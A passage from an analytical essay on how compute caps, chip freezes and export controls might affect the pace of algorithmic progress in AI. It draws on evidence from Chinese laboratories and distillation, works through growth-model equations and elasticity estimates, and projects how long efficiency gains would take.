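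A cap could also lead researchers to discard good ideas. Multi-query attention made the team's smaller model a third less efficient to train and made little difference to the larger one. Its main benefit comes when a trained model generates text, and this benefit matters most for large models. Its inventor measured a speed-up of about 12x. According to Josephson, researchers first tested it in 2019 on models too small to have memory problems, so few saw its value. Anyone restricted to small models would have had little reason to adopt it.

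People disagree about how often this would happen. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal most scale-dependent effects and far more than an independent researcher has. If Josephson is right, Davidson's evidence is of little use for predicting the effect of a 16-H100 cap, because the researchers behind that progress were never working under one. It is better evidence that a run cap would do fairly little harm to discovery, since their experiments would all fit under it.

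### Exogenous to whom

The discussion so far covers only researchers subject to the cap, but a laboratory also learns from researchers elsewhere, who publish papers, release models and change jobs. For a small laboratory, nearly all algorithmic progress comes from outside and would continue if the laboratory closed its research department. Progress is therefore close to exogenous for that laboratory, even though it may depend heavily on how much research is done worldwide.

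Suppose that algorithms improve 3x per year worldwide, that everyone learns of every discovery immediately, and that halving a country's research halves its discoveries. The effect of that halving on the worldwide rate depends on the country's share of the world's discoveries.

| Who halves its research | Share of the world's discoveries | Yearly factor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A small country | 10% | 2.8x |
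| The leading country | 80% | 1.9x |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.7x |

The shares are invented, and real ideas don't spread instantly or add up so neatly. If laboratories often make the same discovery independently, losing one of them slows progress less than the table suggests. But the example shows why two careful people can look at the same industry and disagree about whether the rate is fixed. An adviser to the small country can use 3x for its own plans with almost no error. The same figure would be badly wrong for the leading country and even further off for a world government.

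Growth economists have long treated technology as given for a small economy that imports its machines and textbooks, even if that technology depends on research done elsewhere.

### Chinese laboratories under American chip controls

China is the nearest thing to a test of a cap. American rules prevent Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, and the Dutch government joined the United States in blocking sales of the machines needed to make such chips. Chinese laboratories therefore do research with much less compute than their American competitors, though they read the same papers.

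Estimates of the compute gap vary with what people compare. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the leading American laboratories' advantage at roughly 16x, including the compute Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a gap of about 5x between the two countries. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times more compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

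Yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading openly released Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap because American companies delay releasing their best models.

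Chinese laboratories have not fallen further behind, despite a 16x gap in research compute. They should have if algorithmic progress depended only on a country's own compute, so this is good evidence that a follower's rate of progress depends heavily on discoveries made elsewhere.

It is weaker evidence about caps, because Chinese computing power kept growing under the controls. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Companies bought some of these chips legally, smuggled others and rented most of the rest in data centres abroad, chiefly in Malaysia and Singapore. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho suspects that the capability gap stayed about the same because the compute gap did.

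DeepSeek is the example people most often cite of progress without much compute. Its engineers made real advances, and scarcity is one reason. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a congressional committee on China, attributes the Chinese industry's concentration on efficient models partly to its limited access to large-scale compute and capital. But the published experiments behind the five innovations that Barnett's list credits to DeepSeek used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or 10^23 each on average. That average is a hundred times what the tightest cap in the table above would allow. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

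It is also unclear whether scarcity has made Chinese laboratories more inventive than American ones. Ho argues that compute-rich laboratories can run more tests, gain more from scale-dependent methods and pay more for the best researchers. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. He accepts, though, that companies short of compute have a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a company with a huge training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also finds no strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently, and argues that most advances spread quickly from one country to the other.

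### How much of the catching up is copying

Knowledge reaches a follower in several ways, and a cap affects them differently. Published ideas are the easiest to obtain. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team built a rival within seven months of its release, before DeepMind had published most of the details. The rival scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, other laboratories released theirs within months, some using several times less training compute.

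Knowing that something is possible also tells a follower what to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched. At the time, DeepSeek was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

But copying ideas does not by itself close a gap in compute. Ho asks whether a source of efficiency helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, because a trick that both can use leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Ideas travel in both directions, since American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers and researchers move from poor laboratories to rich ones at least as readily as the other way. A follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and then months to train a new model, during which the leader moves on.

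Distillation is lopsided in the way Ho requires, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. This figure deserves some caution because it is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on both chips and distillation.

The Institute for Progress estimates that American laboratories should lead by about 13 months, based on the 16x difference in compute and how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. The actual lead is roughly half that, and the institute attributes about 6.5 months of the shortfall to distillation. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Ho, using some of the same evidence, estimates a "several-fold" saving in compute, enough to narrow a tenfold gap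 but not to close it.

Both estimates rely on distillation experiments, in which smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. The results vary greatly with the test and the size of the smaller model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model nearly as large scored 72.6%, but one about 25 times smaller scored only 28.9%. Ho also notes that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on one set of mathematics problems, but by only several times on a set of science questions. He gives more weight to broad comparisons, such as one in which an open model called Olmo 3, built with a pipeline that included distillation, beat other models of its size with a sixth of the data.

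At the growth rates used earlier for the frontier, 3x a year from algorithms and 4.5x from training compute, effective compute rises 13.5x per year. A 16x deficit in compute then amounts to a lag of 12.8 months, almost exactly the Institute's 13. This calculation assumes that both countries have the same algorithms. The 13 to 14 months therefore looks more like the lag China would have without distillation but with every American idea still available, although ChinaTalk treats it as the lag if China could not follow the United States at all. Chinese laboratories that had to rediscover those ideas alone, with a sixteenth of the compute, would fall further behind.

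Some people who train models think distillation matters less than this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at Zyphra, an American developer that also distils from other models, argues that the copied data mostly gives a model a start before reinforcement learning, which produces the big improvements. Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write examples, but they could hire them if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* agrees that distillation can speed up catching up in particular areas, but judges the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described as very mixed.

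Events in late 2026 may help settle the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have started hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspected copying. Anthropic reports that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. American officials have also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had reported that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had delayed its releases for lack of chips, and that China's lag might grow to about nine months, from three to six.

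If the lag does widen, Chinese laboratories' progress depended more on American policy than a fixed rate implies. It will be hard to tell which policy was responsible, because the supplies of chips and copied data tightened at the same time. Part of any change on the best-known index will also come from its publisher's recent changes to the tests.

### A cap in one country and a cap everywhere

A country that caps only its own laboratories still receives foreign ideas, so its algorithmic efficiency falls behind less than its research does. The effect on progress abroad depends on how much other countries were learning from that country's research. If the Netherlands capped its training runs, for example, forecasters could leave their estimate of the world's rate unchanged.

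Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since rivals who do not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* takes this passage as its starting point. Amodei's limit is right if Chinese progress continues at its present speed whatever American companies do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) dispute that condition. They argue that the number that matters is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and that part of what Chinese models can do comes from American models, chips and data.

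A rough calculation shows the size of the disagreement. Suppose the American frontier stops while Chinese laboratories are seven months behind. At their old pace, they would draw level in seven months. But copying can only bring them up to the stopped frontier, and they would have to pass it by their own efforts. The Institute estimates that without copying they would be 13 months behind, so overtaking would take about 13 months, or longer if their algorithms also improved more slowly without new American research to draw on. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, gave this limit as a reason for banning his researchers from distilling other companies' models. He thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let them get ahead.

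The kind of cap also matters. A limit on the size of American training runs would let American researchers keep experimenting, and whatever they published would help everyone else. A freeze on American chips would reduce both their experiments and the supply of stronger models for others to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that under restrictions on inputs, including compute, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. This is less certain than it sounds, because the 6.5-month figure behind it comes from a handful of experiments.

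Under a global cap, there would be no uncapped laboratory to learn from, and the stock of strong models to distil would stop growing unless someone broke the rules. Any remaining progress would have to come from research the cap permits, so the relevant evidence would be the kind Barnett collected rather than the record of how fast followers catch up.

A secret project would be an exception, because it could combine everything the capped laboratories published with its own hidden compute. Its algorithms would improve at the pace of the whole world's permitted research even if it did no research itself. An inspector estimating how much compute such a project needs should therefore start from the rate of progress in the open literature under the cap, then add whatever the project could discover from experiments that nobody else is allowed to run.

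## Estimating how the rate responds to compute and researchers

To calculate how fast algorithms will improve under a cap, a forecaster needs to know which experiments the cap permits. They also need an equation that relates progress to research, and values for its parameters. The equation is decades old and fairly simple, but good values are hard to find.

### The research equation

The standard equation comes from Jones's 1995 growth model. Applied to algorithms, it is

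dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × S

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets how much progress a unit of effort brings. β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as A grows. If β is 0.5, a laboratory whose algorithms have become 4x more efficient needs twice as much effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

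If experiment compute is the only input that matters, research effort is S = E^λ, where E is experiment compute and λ measures how strongly effort responds to it. Doubling compute doubles effort if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because parallel experiments partly repeat one another.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = θ × S / A^β

(Growth rates here are natural logarithms of yearly factors, so 3x per year is a g of 1.10.) If S stays constant while A rises, the denominator grows and progress slows. The rate holds steady only if S grows exactly as fast as A^β. Since A^β grows at β × g, the steady rate is

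g = (growth rate of S) / β

With S = E^λ, the growth rate of S is λ times that of E, so the steady rate of progress is λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If experiment compute triples every year and r is 0.8, efficiency ends up growing by 3^0.8, or about 2.4x, per year. Progress tends towards the steady rate because A^β grows faster than S when algorithms improve faster than that rate, which slows progress, and more slowly than S when they improve more slowly, which speeds it up.

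A fixed rate is a special case of this equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that growth is exogenous when β and λ are zero, so g equals the constant θ. Anyone who assumes that a cap will not affect algorithmic progress is therefore claiming that improvements never get harder to find and that more research does not produce them any faster.

### Why a steady trend fits every version

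Suppose experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year for a decade. The table shows three pairs of values that fit this history perfectly and, for each pair, how fast algorithms would improve just after experiment compute suddenly halved.

| β | λ | Progress during the decade | Progress just after compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3x per year | 3x per year |
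| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3x per year | 2.3x per year |
| 1 | 1 | 3x per year | 1.7x per year |

The equation produces a constant rate whenever inputs grow at a constant rate, so more data from the same decade would not distinguish the rows. Only a change in the growth of compute would distinguish them. The last two rows, which both have an r of 1, are also hard to tell apart. Data from steady growth can identify only the ratio of λ to β, but the immediate effect of a cut depends on λ alone.

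Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem when they re-examined a well-known study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. The study compared US productivity with the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, and the two series have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 66 yearly observations are about as useful for estimating β and λ separately as three uncorrelated ones.

Their best fit gave a β of 5.4 and a λ of 1.3, but with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (λ = 0, p = 0.13). When they refitted the equation to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress.

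Few people would conclude that research does nothing for productivity. The data are just too smooth to show the effect.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Because steady growth reveals r, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs gives a quick estimate of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does this for the leading AI companies. Their staff grew 2x to 3x per year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x per year. The paper weights each input by its share of research spending, reasoning that a company minimising its costs spends most on the inputs that contribute most. It uses a round figure of 3x per year for the growth of research effort and the same rate for algorithmic progress, so its estimate of r is about 1.

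Most of the uncertainty in r comes from the rate of progress. With effort growing 3x per year, Anson Ho's estimate of 10x per year for all training would make r about 2.1. The paper also cites the MIT team's finding that pre-training efficiency rose about 2.5x per year at frontier scale but 1.5x at small scale, which would make r 0.83 and 0.37 respectively. For a cap on the size of training runs, a figure nearer 0.37 is better, at least for pre-training, because part of the frontier rate came from larger runs and more research would not replace that part.

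*GATE* uses a default of 0.32, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. That default is close to the small-scale figure but hard to reconcile with steady progress of 3x per year, which would have required research inputs to grow about 31x per year.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software.

| Field | Research input | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Tests run | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
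| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check logical conditions | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

The last four rows are much weaker evidence than the first. For each field the team had only one figure for progress over the whole period, so they combined it with deliberately vague prior assumptions about β and λ. The ranges are 90% intervals that assume the equation is right. Counting authors also leaves out compute. If computer vision researchers had more computing power each year, the estimate attributes to the researchers some progress that came from compute, and r is too high.

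Chess is the one case with enough data to test the equation properly. Volunteers improve the Stockfish engine by submitting changes, which a shared platform tests, so the number of tests per day is a fair measure of experiments. The researchers converted the engine's rating into software efficiency at 255 points between 2013 and 2024. Because testing did not rise in step with efficiency, they could estimate both β, at 0.48 (standard error 0.07), and λ, at 0.39 (standard error 0.08).

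They also compared the full equation with a fixed-rate version, in which λ is zero, and a statistical test rejected the fixed rate (p = 0.004). When they fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest, the full equation did slightly better. This is the most direct evidence that software progress depends on how much experimenting people do. However, the team acknowledges that progress may also affect testing, since volunteers may run more tests when the engine seems to be improving. They looked for an outside event that had changed the amount of testing for unrelated reasons but found no suitable one.

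The chess data also show that the quick method of dividing growth rates can greatly overestimate r. Software efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, three times the careful estimate. The method works when both growth rates are steady, and in chess they were not. Nobody knows whether they are for language models, so the estimate of 1 for AI companies could be off by a similar factor.

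### How much a sudden loss of compute would slow research

The immediate effect of a cut in compute depends on compute's exponent in research effort. With an exponent of 0.5, a fourfold cut halves the speed of progress, turning 3x per year into 1.7x (the square root of 3). Most estimates of this exponent for AI research come from asking people.

The AI Futures Model, the forecasting simulation mentioned earlier, relies on interviews and surveys. It assumes that 10x more experiment compute gives about 2.5x more research effort, an exponent of 0.4, and that 100x more human programmers would raise research effort only about 2x. One of the modellers increased the 2x to 3x to allow for other kinds of research labour, which gives an exponent of about 0.24.

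With experiment compute growing 3x per year and the workforce 2x, research effort grows about 1.8x per year, and compute accounts for roughly 70% of that growth. Earlier calculations set d, the share of algorithmic progress that depends on growing compute, at zero or a half. After a freeze on compute, d would rise gradually towards 0.7. If this growth in effort produces algorithmic progress of 3x per year, β is about 0.55, close to the figure for chess.

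Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that with the same human researchers and 5x less compute, algorithmic progress would be about 2x slower. He starts from an exponent of 0.5, which gives a 2.2x slowdown, and checks it against survey figures behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which imply an exponent of 0.43. Because of this check, his estimate is not fully independent of the AI Futures figure, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between separate groups would.

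In a related discussion, he used an exponent of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour, and assumed that hardware was growing 4x per year and effective labour 1.6x. These figures imply that research effort grows about 2.3x per year, so algorithmic progress of 3.5x per year would mean an r of 1.5.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asks what would happen if labour became abundant. It reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine that the company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. This would amount to 900 times as much labour. The interviewees thought progress might be 2x to 20x faster, but stressed that they were very unsure.

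Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed about how far better planning could make up for this. Some thought researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much they could improve. Others expected large gains from avoiding misguided experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and sharing results more quickly.

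A 2x to 20x gain from 900 times the labour implies an exponent on labour between 0.10 and 0.44. If the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, the exponent on compute is between 0.56 and 0.90. That range is probably too high, because the exponents may add up to less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The sample was also small and drawn from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviewers said it was weighted towards people who expect fast progress.

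Company spending offers a check that does not rely on opinions about hypothetical companies. According to The Information, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. If it divided its budget efficiently, the exponent on compute is compute's share of the total, or 0.59. But companies may not divide their budgets efficiently, because hiring and managing people quickly is difficult and some chips come through partnerships instead of at market prices. One critic of this kind of calculation guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5x the output from doubling its researchers and only 1.18x from doubling its chips, yet it spends more on chips.

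| Evidence | Exponent on compute | Effect of 5x less compute |
|---|---|---|
| One critic's guess about Anthropic | 0.24 | 1.5x slower |
| Stockfish tests | 0.39 | 1.9x slower |
| AI Futures Model | 0.40 | 1.9x slower |
| Greenblatt | 0.43–0.5 | 2.0–2.2x slower |
| OpenAI's spending in 2024 | 0.59 | 2.6x slower |
| Forethought's interviews, if exponents add up to 1 | 0.56–0.90 | 2.5–4.2x slower |

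The evidence is mostly opinion, but it makes a fixed rate look unlikely. Even the lowest estimate implies that a fivefold cut in inputs would slow progress by a third, and a reasonable central estimate is that it would slow progress by about half. The effect of larger cuts is harder to assess because a single exponent may no longer describe it.

### Whether researchers can stand in for compute

A constant exponent amounts to assuming a Cobb-Douglas production function, the form that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses for research that relies on deep learning:

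S = E^a × L^(1−a)

L is the number of researchers and a is the exponent on compute. In this formula, a given percentage increase in researchers always adds the same percentage to research effort, however little compute they have. So a laboratory left with a thousandth of its chips could make up the loss by hiring enough people. That seems optimistic, because researchers need compute to test some ideas.

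Economists use a more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), when they want to allow for bottlenecks. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

S = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can raise effort. If compute stays at its present level, effort can never exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level, however many researchers are added.

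The table applies the formula to a laboratory that keeps all its researchers but loses compute. The last column is instead for a laboratory with unchanged compute and unlimited researchers.

| ρ | Elasticity | 5x less compute | 100x less compute | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.8x slower | 2.8x slower | no ceiling |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 2.2x slower | 10x slower | no ceiling |
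| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.4x slower | 17x slower | at most 32x faster |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.5x slower | 26x slower | at most 5.7x faster |
| No substitution | 0 | 5x slower | 100x slower | no faster |

The first four rows differ little for a fivefold cut, so a forecaster considering a modest restriction can mostly ignore the choice of formula. For a hundredfold cut, they range from 2.8x to 26x. A strict hardware cap would put large laboratories in the second situation, where the value of ρ matters more than anything else in the equation.

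Estimates of ρ come mainly from other industries. A 2014 study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Researchers at Epoch AI have used this estimate to illustrate how compute might hold back AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives −1.2 to −0.15 as the usual range of economic estimates of ρ.

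Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company should buy far more compute per employee if the two substitute easily, and hardly change its mix if research needs both in fixed proportions.

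Two ways of measuring compute gave contradictory estimates of how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other. With compute measured in FLOP, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for doubtful data, suggesting that they are good substitutes. The second measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, and companies kept paying for them. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean no substitution.

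Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version but said it had changed their minds only a little. Their headcounts included sales and administrative staff. They also had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and used it for every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so it could have produced much of the second result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

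The choice between the two versions matters for policy as well as statistics. If research depends on total compute, a freeze on chips stops one of its inputs from growing. If it depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, a cap on run size might even help researchers, because experiments would no longer have to grow to match the largest models.

### Davidson's objections to strong bottlenecks

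Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would make compute a weaker bottleneck than the manufacturing figure suggests. He was asking whether progress could accelerate if labour became abundant while compute stayed fixed, so some of his reasons apply to a cap better than others do.

One reason is that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about 2x. He calls it "heroic" to use them to predict the effect of a change of several orders of magnitude. The same problem applies to a severe cut in compute, which is a reason to distrust the 26x in the table. The true figure could be higher or lower.

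He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find easier substitution. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms cannot do much with a sudden influx of workers but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix. Laboratories under a cap could likewise learn to do more with small experiments. If so, the slowdown would ease after the first years, and an estimate based on how researchers work today would exaggerate the cap's long-run effect.

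Davidson's argument from the maximum speed of progress is more speculative. A ρ of −0.4 implies that no number of researchers, however brilliant, could make algorithms improve more than about 6x faster with today's compute. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he finds any ceiling below 10x implausible and doubts ceilings below 30x. Part of his reasoning is that smarter researchers contribute more than extra researchers of the same ability. This point matters less under a cap that leaves the existing workforce in place.

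The dispute over experiments is the most relevant to a cap. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, and need compute only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, and so can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. An opponent can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not increase their number because developers use the saved compute to build better models.

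Davidson again replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago.

This is a good argument, but the rate of progress he cites includes gains that came from larger runs. If scale-dependent methods became more valuable as runs grew, they could have masked a slowdown in the discovery of new methods. That slowdown could have been large, since the MIT reconstruction attributed most of the gain up to 2023 to scale-dependent methods. A steady overall rate therefore does not show that research was equally productive throughout.

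The history of AI therefore does not settle the elasticity. Laboratories have had more compute and more researchers nearly every year, and nobody has observed a leading one keep its staff while losing most of its chips. Chinese laboratories are the closest case, but they can use ideas from abroad, and their compute kept growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests ways companies could measure how progress responds to compute and researchers. The best test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, but it would be expensive. A much cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Answers from people who allocate chips every week would be better evidence than manufacturing data, but they would still be opinions about small changes.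 Asking about losing 99% of their compute would come closer to the effect of a strict cap, but few managers have experience that would help them answer.

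## Projecting efficiency under a cap or a freeze, with numbers

Nobody has measured β or the exponent on compute well enough to predict when a cap would end. A forecaster can still put plausible values into the research equation and compare the results with the fixed-rate projection. The following example uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast. Algorithmic efficiency starts out improving 3x per year, β is 0.4, and the aim is to find how long efficiency takes to rise 1,000x.

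### A worked example

With β at 0.4, progress holds steady at 3x per year only if research effort S grows by a factor of 3^0.4 each year, or about 55%. Suppose it has done so for years, and then a policy slows its growth. If A and S both equal 1 on the day the policy starts, the research equation has the solution

A^β = 1 + β × g₀ × W

g₀ is the starting growth rate, ln 3 or 1.10, and W is the total research effort since the policy began, measured in years of work at the starting level. For a thousandfold gain, A^0.4 must reach 15.8. If effort stays constant, W rises by 1 and the right-hand side by 0.44 each year, so the gain takes 34 years. If effort keeps growing 55% a year, it takes 6.3 years, the same as at a fixed 3x per year.

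A freeze on chips would probably fall between these two, because companies could still hire. Under the AI Futures parameters, compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort, so a chip freeze would leave effort growing at about 30% of its old rate, or 14% a year. The thousandfold gain would then take 13 years.

| Efficiency gain needed | Effort grows 55% a year (fixed 3x) | Effort grows 14% a year | Effort stops growing |
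|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 100x | 4.2 years | 7.2 years | 12.1 years |
| 1,000x | 6.3 years | 12.9 years | 33.8 years |

Assuming a fixed rate misstates the time to close a tenfold gap by about a year at most, but it can misstate the time for a thousandfold gap by decades, because each further improvement is harder to find and effort no longer grows to compensate. Changing the starting rate only rescales the table. At 10x per year instead of 3x, with β still at 0.4, every entry shrinks by 52%.

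The value of β strongly affects one column and has surprisingly little effect on another. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecasting model by Thomas Kwa that uses the same research equation, assumes β is between 0.3 and 1. Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses". The next table gives the time to a thousandfold gain for a range of β values, each with the growth in effort that would have produced a steady 3x per year before the policy.

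| β | Growth in effort before the policy | 30% of that growth continues | Effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% a year | 9.7 years | 13.6 years |
| 0.3 | 39% a year | 11.4 years | 21 years |
| 0.4 | 55% a year | 12.9 years | 34 years |
| 0.55 | 83% a year | 14.6 years | 72 years |
| 1 | 200% a year | 17.3 years | about 900 years |

If effort keeps growing at 30% of its old rate, progress settles at 30% of its old rate, whatever the value of β. β affects only how quickly that happens, so the projections range from 10 to 17 years. If effort stops growing, progress has no steady rate to settle at, and the projections range from 14 years to nine centuries. The nine-century figure isn't a literal forecast, but the difference between the ranges suggests that whether the research workforce keeps growing may matter more in a long freeze than the exact value of β.

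The share of growth in research effort that would survive a chip freeze is uncertain. In METR's model, compute grows 2.6x a year and the number of researchers doubles. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, compute supplies about 82% of the growth in research effort, not counting work by AI systems. A freeze would then leave 18% of that growth instead of 30%, and with β at 0.4, the thousandfold efficiency gain would take about 16 years.

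### How a freeze differs from a one-off cut

A freeze holds research effort constant, so algorithms at first improve as fast as before, then more slowly as the remaining ideas get harder to find. Taking chips away lowers research effort immediately. If research effort scales with compute to the power of 0.4, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the effort, and progress of 3x per year falls at once to about 1.55x.

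The table shows the yearly factor by which algorithms are improving at each moment, with β at 0.4. In the last column, effort drops on the first day and then grows 55% a year again from the lower level.

| Years since the policy began | Effort grows 14% a year | Effort stops growing | Tenfold cut in experiment compute, then normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00x | 3.00x | 1.55x |
| 1 | 2.35x | 2.15x | 1.74x |
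| 2 | 2.04x | 1.79x | 1.96x |
| 5 | 1.68x | 1.41x | 2.56x |
| 10 | 1.50x | 1.23x | 2.94x |

If research effort stops growing entirely, progress takes about three and a half years to slow as much as it does on the first day of the tenfold cut. But the slowdown from the cut is temporary if effort starts growing again. A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its experiment compute and then resumes normal growth reaches the thousandfold gain after 8.3 years, two years late, and stays about two years behind, as Jones's growth model predicts. If the law also holds research effort at the lower level, the thousandfold gain takes about 85 years.

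The 1.55x figure depends on the exponent on compute. Kwa's ranges imply an exponent between 0.52 and 0.88, which is higher than most of the estimates described earlier. With those values, a tenfold cut in compute would leave progress at 1.2x to 1.4x per year.

A secret project under an international agreement would face such a cut. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team behind the *AI 2040* scenario expects that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team's modelling gives it roughly a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040. That figure is low partly because inspectors might find the project, so it isn't an estimate of algorithmic progress alone.

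A project with 1/30 of the leaders' compute needs a 30-fold efficiency gain to reach where they were. At a fixed 3x per year, that takes 3.1 years. If research effort instead falls by a factor of 30^0.4, or 3.9, and then stays constant, progress starts at 1.33x per year and slows, so the same gain takes about 26 years. A real project would do better, because it could also read whatever legal laboratories published.

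A run cap on its own doesn't reduce research effort, so the research equation predicts no slowdown. Effort might even rise slightly, since chips that would have trained a larger model could run experiments instead. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that final training runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. Moving all of that to experiments would add 11% to experiment compute and about 4% to research effort. A run cap does remove the gain from larger runs, which the equation doesn't represent. A forecaster has to take that gain out of the starting rate, for example by using 1.3x to 1.7x per year, the range for pre-training at a fixed scale or capability.

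### A projection from compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues use the research equation to forecast what AI systems can do. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and in the main model, experiment compute is the only input to research.

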